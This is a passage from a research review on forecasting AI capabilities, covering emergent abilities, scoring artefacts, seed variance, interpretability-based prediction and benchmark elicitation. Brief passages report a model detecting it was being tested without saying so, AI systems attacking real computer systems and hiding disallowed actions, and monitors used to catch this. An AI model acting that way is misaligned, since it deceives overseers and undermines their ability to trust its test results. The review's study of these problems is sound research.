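Greenblatt had considered it a serious possibility, though not his central forecast, that models would reach an 8-hour horizon at 50% success by August 2025. GPT-5, the best model at the time, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. The 8-hour figure was 3.5 times too high, but METR estimates that a model passed it about six months later.

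Different scorecards can support opposite conclusions about whether forecasters expect AI progress to be too fast or too slow. By early September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed because the predicted events had not happened in time. One of them was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the most prominent public predictions, which tend to be bold, whereas Todd mostly scored forecasting panels, whose median answers tend to be cautious. Many of the forecasts on Todd's list also concern mathematics and coding, so one unexpected acceleration could have made most of them too low. They are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses.

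A forecast can be wrong about particular numbers and still do well overall. *AI 2027* missed on SWE-bench, but Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. Similarly, anyone who extended the original time-horizon trend from March 2025 was right that models would handle much longer tasks. The doubling time they assumed was too long by a factor of less than two, but that was enough to make the predicted level too low by a factor of nearly four.

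These records support forecasts of general progress over a year or so better than forecasts of when a particular ability will arrive. The time horizon measures all tasks by how long they take people, so it can't show which kinds of work models will master first. In autumn 2026, for example, AI agents produced a computer-checked proof for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, while METR's staff found no useful designs among the evaluations that models wrote for them.

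## Do abilities on tasks grow smoothly?

Developers can use small models to anticipate an ability in a larger one only if the ability starts to show before it becomes useful or dangerous. If scores stay at chance up to some unknown size and then rise sharply, a developer could test every small model and still get no warning.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases that looked like this. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition, until training compute reached about $2\times10^{22}$ operations. On MMLU, models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while some trained with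 $3\times10^{23}$ to $5\times10^{23}$ operations did much better. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cites the earlier paper's list of 137 such abilities.

A score that stays flat as models grow can still rise at larger scale. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had broadly the same design, later beat chance after about $2.5\times10^{24}$ training operations.

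The thresholds also varied between model families. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before it made progress on the same arithmetic problems. Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data might lower it.

### How a strict score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

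$$\text{score} \approx p^L$$

The table applies this to answers of ten tokens.

| Accuracy per token | Answers entirely correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.97 | 74% | 0.3 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the score barely moves at first and then climbs steeply. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, a model with a true score of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting none right, which would make it look as if it had no ability.

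Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. When they kept the strict score but added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Finally, they made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough metric.

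This is strong evidence that a score can jump without a sudden change in the model, but much weaker evidence that developers can predict the score. An answer with nine of its ten digits correct is little use to people who need a correct sum, so they still need a forecast of how often the model will get every digit right.

That forecast would have to be very precise. If a developer expects a per-token accuracy of 0.95, give or take 0.02, the score on ten-token answers could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. The developer would also need to know how errors cluster, because tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge. With a per-token accuracy of 0.9, a model would score 90% if all its errors fell in one tenth of the answers, but 0% if every answer contained exactly one error.

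Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell in small models while their scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't predict from this drop how large a model had to be for its scores to rise.

Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese test, during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only when pretraining loss fell below a certain level. A developer could use that level to predict when later models trained on similar data will start to improve, but only after seeing some model cross it.

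### Why wrong answers matter in multiple-choice tests

To predict a multiple-choice score, we need to know the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model divides its probability among four options and gives the correct one 40%. It gets the question right if the other three have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 60%.

Schaeffer and colleagues, in their 2024 study of how software turns probabilities into scores, measured how much predictability each step loses. They used five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a model's training compute and its result, then counted the questions for which it was above 0.75. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the steps were as follows:

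1. They began with the log-probability of the correct answer among all possible continuations. About 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75.
2. Converting the logarithm into a probability kept the models in the same order, so their rank correlation did not change.
3. Rescaling the probabilities so that the options add up to 1 cut the share of questions to about 40%.
4. Marking the top option right or wrong lowered it further.

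Most of the loss in predictability happens at the third step, where the wrong options first affect the result. The table shows how, using invented probabilities for one question and three models of increasing size.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| Probability of the other two together | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
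| Correct option's share of the total | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Brier score over all four options (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Result | right | wrong | right |

The probability of the correct option doubles each time, but the model's answer goes from right to wrong and back to right. The Brier score also gets worse and then better, even though it is continuous. In the real data, replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not restore the correlation lost at the third step. The same change smoothed the curves for LaMDA in the 2023 paper, but a smooth curve can still be hard to predict.

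These correlations are for single questions, and a benchmark's average could be easier to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations do not simply cancel out, because moving probability between wrong options changes the result only when one of them is competing with the correct answer. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. This may be difficult, since models that give the correct option the same probability can give wrong options probabilities that differ by several orders of magnitude.

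### How often simple curves work

Lourie, Hu and Cho asked how common irregular curves are in practice. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study that had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text, and plotted each task score against loss on a separate validation text. On 18 tasks, or 39%, the scores closely followed a simple curve that becomes a straight line after a transformation of the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

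- **Inverse:** scores fell as loss improved.
- **Nonmonotonic:** scores changed direction.
- **Noisy:** scores rose, but with a lot of scatter.
- **Trendless:** scores had no clear relationship with loss.
- **Breakthrough:** scores stayed flat and then rose along an S-shaped curve.

The choice of validation text could reverse a comparison between training sets. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner, even though the models and their CoQA scores had not changed.

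The trend also depended on the details of the experiment. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared the 46-task study with another that shared ten of its tasks. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had a visible trend in the first study but not in the second, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

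The 39% figure therefore applies to one set of models and tests, and could be quite different for another. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that downstream scaling laws are unreliable "under current practice" and that better methods may overcome the difficulties. In a later paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues write that well-chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it.

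A study at Apple shows how well prediction can work under favourable conditions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the intermediate step of predicting loss and fitted the score $Q$ directly to training compute $C$:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

OpenAI used this form for its HumanEval forecast. It also follows from the ten-token example if the loss per token falls towards zero as a power of compute, because $-\log Q$ is ten times that loss. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski's team first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as 0.

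They fitted the formula to models trained with up to $6\times10^{21}$ operations and tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The error averaged 2.0 points across twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

These results don't contradict the 39% figure, because the Apple team avoided several of the conditions that make performance hard to predict. They kept the mix of training data and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. The method can forecast how far an existing ability will improve but, like OpenAI's, can't predict an ability that no small model shows.

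### Getting a signal from models that score zero

The best recent attempt to solve that problem makes the test easier until small models can do some of it. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence their choice of each token. They found that scores rose smoothly as the amount of help increased, and that more help had much the same effect as more compute. Leaving out the limits that they add at the top and bottom of the curve, their formula is

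$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}$$

Here $C$ is the logarithm of compute and $H$ is the amount of help.

For example, suppose the expression in brackets is $2c + 6H - 5$, where $c$ is the number of tenfold increases in compute above $10^{20}$ operations. A model trained with $10^{20}$ operations would score 0.7% without help, which is hard to tell from zero. It would score 12% with $H = 0.5$ and 73% with $H = 1$. Researchers could estimate all three constants by comparing small models at several levels of help. They could then set $H$ to zero and predict that a model with 1,000 times the compute would score 73% unaided.

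In the main test, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with $10^{23}$ operations, using only models trained with up to $10^{20}$. Their forecast was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the unaided scores of the same models was off by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

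This is impressive for a 1,000-fold extrapolation, but the large model already existed, and the team chose the form of the curve after studying models of all sizes. The method also needs worked solutions or a stronger model. A developer can get these for school mathematics, but perhaps not for an ability that no existing model has.

### Differences between training runs

Most scaling studies train one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of the random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 copies of a small transformer at each size with different seeds. They trained the models to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

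At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As models grew, the most common score jumped, but the share of successful copies and their average score mostly rose gradually. Performance improved steadily with size for some seeds and jumped for others.

Suppose successful training runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at four model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises evenly, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. A researcher who trains one model of each size would not see those averages, because every result would be either 5% or 90%. In 54% of cases, the scores would jump from 5% to 90% once and stay there as size increased, but the size at which they jumped would vary if the experiment were repeated.

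For this reason, even a perfect scaling law for the average score is of limited use to a developer who trains one model. At the third size, the law would correctly predict an average of 56%, but the developer's model would score at least 34 points above or below that. A more useful forecast would give a 60% chance of a score near 90%.

These experiments also showed a real threshold. No model with fewer than three layers could handle the longer numbers, but some copies with three layers could. Success only became the most common outcome well above that size, so a researcher training one model of each size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

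The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token in the answer, so strict marking didn't create them. Training hundreds of larger models from scratch would have taken too much compute, so the team instead randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and trained 80 copies further on news articles and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, one group of copies scored near 0% on MMLU because they did not give valid answers, while the other scored 25% or more. All 80 copies of a model three times the size scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. In this experiment, luck mainly decided whether a model learned the answer format, which is much simpler than the knowledge MMLU is meant to test.

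*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences in ordinary language models. The study covered ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between two saved checkpoints. The jump came at different times in different runs, and some small models never learned the task. Larger models learned earlier on average, and all models with at least 160 million parameters learned to continue repeated sequences.

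The researchers also found a likely cause. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, and this recovered most of the improvement. Before the jump, the model had apparently learned most of the computation but not which parts of the text to attend to. (These jumps differ from grokking, which comes after a model has learned its training examples.) The tasks were simple and all the models were small, so the experiment doesn't show how much luck affects a frontier model's ability to write software.

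### When larger models do worse

Extrapolating from smaller models can also wrongly predict whether larger ones will do better or worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) used a public contest to identify 11 tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested these tasks on PaLM models trained with up to five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four of the 11.

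Their explanation is that these tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. For example, a model asked to copy a famous line with one word changed might write the original line instead. A small model may not know the line, a medium one may know it and write it unchanged, and a large one may follow the instruction. A forecaster with results from only the small and medium models would predict that performance would keep falling as models grow.

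Luck can produce a similar pattern. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though average accuracy among the successful runs kept rising.

Some recent models still do worse than smaller ones on certain tasks. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a smaller vision-language model (one that handles images as well as text) beat a larger one on part of a benchmark. When the researchers asked both models to reason step by step, the smaller one kept a clear lead in 96 cases and the larger one came out ahead in 101. Some of that change would probably have happened on any retest, because the researchers had selected cases in which the smaller model was ahead.

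### Which abilities scale predictably, and how to find out why

Developers can forecast average scores to within a few points when smaller models already do better than chance, the training data and test format stay the same, and the planned model uses up to about seven times as much compute. With hints, similar forecasts may be possible for much larger increases in compute on tasks that have worked solutions. Forecasts are least reliable when every small model scores near chance, when success varies between training runs, or when a distracting task affects models of different sizes in different ways.

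The explanations for sudden jumps are compatible, and different ones may be right for different tasks. Researchers could test which apply to a given task by training about 50 models at each of several sizes on the same data, using different random seeds. They would need to test each model on thousands of questions and record the probability it assigns to each correct token and each wrong option, as well as the final score.

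| Explanation for a jump | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Strict marking | Accuracy per token rises smoothly in every run, and the jump follows from it |
| Competition from wrong answers | The probability of the correct answer rises smoothly, and the score becomes predictable only when the forecast includes the wrong options |
| Luck in training | Models of the same size form two groups even on a continuous measure, and the successful group grows gradually |
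| A size threshold | Nearly all runs improve suddenly at the same size, even on a continuous measure |

Training 50 models with a billion parameters each on 20 billion tokens per model would take about $6\times10^{21}$ operations, less than 1% of the compute for Olmo 3's main pretraining phase. Models of that size can't do many of the tasks that matter most to developers and governments. For those tasks, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with much larger models, or use hints and check that the hints don't change which explanation fits.

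## Do known mechanisms predict untested behaviour?

Interpretability could help forecast whether a particular answer is right, how a model will handle a new kind of input, and which abilities it has. Researchers have predicted fairly well whether the answers of a language model with 8 billion parameters are right. The clearest results on new kinds of input come from networks with fewer than 20 million parameters. Researchers have hardly begun to predict which abilities a large model has.

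### Whether an answer is right

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a mechanism found on familiar inputs can be used to judge which answers to trust on unfamiliar ones. The experiments covered five tasks and mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. According to earlier research, models do this by checking the price against each limit and then combining the two results. Huang's team searched the model's activations for the directions that carry these intermediate results.

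Their main method, counterfactual simulation, transplants an intermediate result from one run of the model into another. Let $r_{\text{new}}$ be an activation from the input in question and $r_{\text{old}}$ the same activation from a familiar input. If the rows of the matrix $Q$ are the directions that carry the intermediate result, the transplanted activation is

$$r = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{old}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{new}}$$

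The first term keeps everything about the familiar input except the intermediate result, and the second supplies that result from the new input. The researchers repeat this with several familiar inputs and count how often the model gives the answer the mechanism implies. If it does so in 18 of 20 transplants, the score is 0.9, which suggests that the model used the mechanism on the new input and answered correctly. If it does so in only 9, the model probably reached its answer in some other way.

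The team then changed details that should not matter, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs, and the model made more mistakes. The table shows how well three methods separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC (guessing gives 0.5). The confidence score is based on the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and the table uses the best of four versions. The probe is trained on the activations at the end of the prompt, using examples of right and wrong answers.

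| Task | Change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits | different currency | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Working out who received an object | names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Recalling facts | different language | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Recalling facts | different examples in the prompt | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
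| MMLU | distracting text | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Withholding knowledge of Harry Potter | rephrased prompt | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested, including these six, but it had no such advantage on familiar inputs. In the price task, the probe scored higher on familiar inputs (0.955, against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation), but changing the currency cut the probe's score much more. Knowing the mechanism therefore helped most when the inputs changed.

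The method depends on researchers already knowing how the model does the task. MMLU questions cover subjects from law to algebra and share little except their multiple-choice format, so the researchers had only a very incomplete account of the mechanism. On familiar MMLU questions, the confidence score did slightly better than the method, at 0.810 to 0.785. The method also ranks answers without giving a probability that each is right, and it works only after the model has answered, whereas the assessors described earlier forecast from the question alone. Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with such forecasts, so it is unclear how much information from the model's internals adds to what can be predicted from a question's difficulty.

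### How a model will generalise

A model can pass every familiar test and still have learned the wrong rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created this situation deliberately. They trained 270 transformers, with between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position $j$ in a string of length $n$. The counting rule requires only that

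$$o(n) = c(n)$$

The nesting rule also requires that $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position, so that the string never closes a bracket it has not opened.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | training |
| `()))` | false | false | training |
| `())(` | true | false | test of which rule the model learned |

Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, about a quarter of the models followed the counting rule perfectly, and about a tenth followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Eighteen one-layer models judged these strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have relied on that shortcut for strings like those in training, because it gets a quarter of those strings wrong.

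Li's team tried to predict each model's rule from its behaviour on familiar strings. They looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, such as the third position in `())(`, from other positions. No one-layer model had such a head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on more than half of the new strings. About a third of the deeper models that followed the rule this often had no such head.

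The researchers also tested the forecasts on held-out models. The table gives the AUROC for identifying the models that followed the nesting rule.

| Information used | Left-out models with familiar training settings | Left-out models with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

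When the training settings were familiar, a forecaster did better by using the settings and ignoring the internals. With new settings, this approach was barely better than guessing, but the internals were still useful.

Two kinds of attention head were signs that a model had learned the nesting rule, but one kind interfered with it. To find out what the heads did, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with heads that had always favoured the positions where nesting failed then followed the rule less often. Models with heads that had favoured those positions only if nesting also failed at the last bracket followed the rule more often.

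The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Researchers who check a circuit by switching it off on familiar inputs may therefore miss components that matter a great deal on new ones.

A second experiment used 79 language models with about 19 million parameters each, trained to turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that uses the sentence's structure moves "does" to the front, while one that moves the first auxiliary verb starts with "Doesn't". A head that attended to the main auxiliary verb predicted which models would use the structure, with an AUROC of 0.76. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their settings could not have predicted this. Disabling the heads had almost no effect.

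Huang's team found that the most reliable signals were those the model uses, while Li's team found reliable signals that the model does not need. These results are compatible because the teams made different comparisons. Huang's team compared answers from a single model, and there is little reason to expect a feature that plays no part in producing an answer to track its correctness when inputs change. Li's team compared many models, so a by-product of learning a rule could identify the models that had learned it. A developer with one frontier model does not have a set of models to compare in this way.

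*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that extends the question to models that solve olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change, such as new side lengths for a triangle. They must predict whether the model will still succeed or will fail on most of the changed versions. The planned test set has 30 private problems and at least eight models, which gives about 240 cases.

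The organisers tried two simple methods on a sample of cases from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A probe on the model's activations was 58% accurate (±7.5 points), and a classifier based on the model's confidence as it reasoned was 69% accurate (±10 points). Guessing would give 50%. The final leaderboard was due on 1 December 2026. Entrants could use token probabilities and other outputs as well as activations, so a high score would not necessarily mean that the winner understood the model's mechanism.

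### Which abilities a model has

Huang's team started with tasks the model could already do, and Li's team chose the two rules before training. Discovering an unknown ability from a model's internals is harder, because it requires a reliable inventory of what the network contains. Many researchers hoped the features found by sparse autoencoders would provide one.

Features can look meaningful even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and an automated labelling process rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. This is possibly because text has a lot of structure, and even a random network preserves some of it in its activations. A feature that responds to legal documents is therefore weak evidence that a model can do legal work.

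In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks* (2025), Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoder features were useful in practice for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. Probes that used these features did worse than ordinary linear probes on the original activations, and the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The ordinary probes also relied on the model's internals, so the result does not count against reading them.

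Li and colleagues cite further evidence that the features are unstable. Two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, and a feature that affects a model's behaviour on one kind of text may not affect it on another.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that describes activations in ordinary language. Two copies of a language model are trained together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. A good reconstruction requires the description to carry information about the activation, but the training does not explicitly reward accurate explanations.

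Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. A model that detects a test may act differently in ordinary use, so its test results may not predict its behaviour there. However, the method's descriptions concern particular inputs, and a list of them would not show the full range of tasks a model can do.

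The clearest case of predicting an ability from a mechanism is still the experiment described earlier, in which Olsson's team modified one-layer networks so that they could form induction heads. The experiment involved a simple ability in small networks, and none of the studies here makes such a prediction for a frontier model.

### Whether a circuit in one model exists in another

Explaining each new model from scratch would be slow, so interpretability would be much more useful for forecasting if circuits found in one model also existed in the next. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no clear principles for deciding when they do. One difficulty is that "the same circuit" can mean several things. Components in two models might do the same job, develop at the same point in training, occupy similar layers,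 connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to similar structures in the weights.

Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, a simple behaviour that induction heads depend on. The study covered nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared at very consistent times, typically after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation across all runs and sizes. In larger models they appeared somewhat earlier and their attention became stronger. Their position in the network was much less consistent, especially between sizes.

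This suggests that researchers can predict roughly when a simple component will form in a similar model, but not exactly where. All the models learned from the same data, though, and Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the output.

Even nearly identical models may differ in more complex behaviour. In Li's bracket experiment, changing only the starting weights or the order of the training data sometimes changed accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points. A researcher who correctly explained one such model could therefore still wrongly predict the behaviour of another with the same design and training data.

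### Why two laboratories changed strategy

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved over the previous year from "ambitious reverse-engineering", which tries to explain whole networks, to "pragmatic interpretability". Neel Nanda, the paper's first author, had also led the study that worked out how a small network adds. The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether the development of artificial general intelligence goes well and on which it has a comparative advantage, and it measures progress by experiment. The sparse autoencoder results show why experiments are useful, because the features had looked promising until researchers compared them with a simple probe on a practical task.

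A year later, Anthropic described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at different levels of detail. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving more practical.

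Lindsey's other reasons are about urgency. Developers often look for problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems including Claude have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Anthropic already uses monitors based on its text-translation tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

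Anthropic's team still wants to make predictions, including about how training will affect a model's alignment. But these mainly concern whether a model will behave well, and a developer could not use them to work out how difficult a program the model can write.

Many researchers still aim for full explanation. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time, and classes it as an approach designed for the worst case. A partial explanation might leave out a dangerous mechanism that no test input has activated, and only a complete explanation could rule this out. But simple tools can sometimes detect a problem without a complete explanation, as the probe did for the model with the 2024 trigger.

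Huang and colleagues' results also give some support to the case for fuller explanation. The more accurately they located a mechanism's variables in the network, the better they could generally predict which answers were right. The improvement stopped once they could reproduce a variable's effects almost perfectly. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted poorly whether it was right, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it later makes a mistake.

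## Do test results hold under other conditions?

Researchers can't yet read a large model's abilities from its internals, so most claims about what a model can do are based on tests. Anyone who relies on a score assumes the model will do about as well under other conditions. The assumption fails if someone later finds a better way to run the model, or if the test measures something other than the ability it is named after. It also fails if real work differs from the test tasks, or if the model detects the test and behaves differently.

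### The same model with different settings

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that builds reasoning tests. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trying things. A model scores higher when it needs fewer actions compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one.

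The two setups differ in what the model can remember. The standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives full results for the previous version of the model at six levels of reasoning effort.

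| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard setup, raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points. On the adapted setup, effort made little difference, and even the worst result was 34 points above the best standard one. A forecaster who saw only the standard results might have expected gradual gains from more reasoning and would have missed the much larger gain from better memory. The adapted setup also cost less, at about $17,000 for the maximum-effort run compared with $26,000 on the standard setup.

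OpenAI had identified the cause about five weeks before it announced that model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes staff's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on these games. OpenAI found that the harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

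OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its products do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs one setup without any provider's special features. ARC Prize now reports both a standard score and an adapted one. The adapted score is the better guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra will do in OpenAI's own products. Choosing a score to compare developers is harder, because the setup can change the size of a lead or reverse it. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8%, 20 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. With its own adapter, Gemini scores 97.5% and is almost level with Astra.

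A low score can also come from a simple fault rather than a lack of ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment on a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which scored 7.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems. On 93% of the problems, the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. After GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of its weights, its score rose to 48.1%. But the unedited model scored between 44% and 52% with its long reasoning mode switched off, which is the default. Similar edits to a Google model that rarely gets stuck repeating itself raised its score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most.

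Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance. Researchers can compare it with scaling by converting a gain from elicitation into the extra training compute that would have produced the same gain. Suppose a new prompting method adds 12 points to a test score, and scores on that test normally rise 5 points each time training compute doubles. The method is then equivalent to 2.4 doublings, or about 5 times the compute. If scores rose only 3 points per doubling, the same 12 points would be equivalent to 16 times the compute.

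In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues made this conversion for methods including tool use, better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold, though they typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The best direct forecasts of task scores, described earlier, extrapolated across about a sevenfold increase in compute. One good method discovered after release can therefore be worth most of that increase, and the developer's original test would not have shown the improvement.

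A score is therefore evidence that a model can do at least that well under the tested conditions, not an upper limit on what it can do. Even the adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup lacked a useful tool, a place to run code. When testers provided one, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and track moving guards. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since the people it tested had no such help.

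### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

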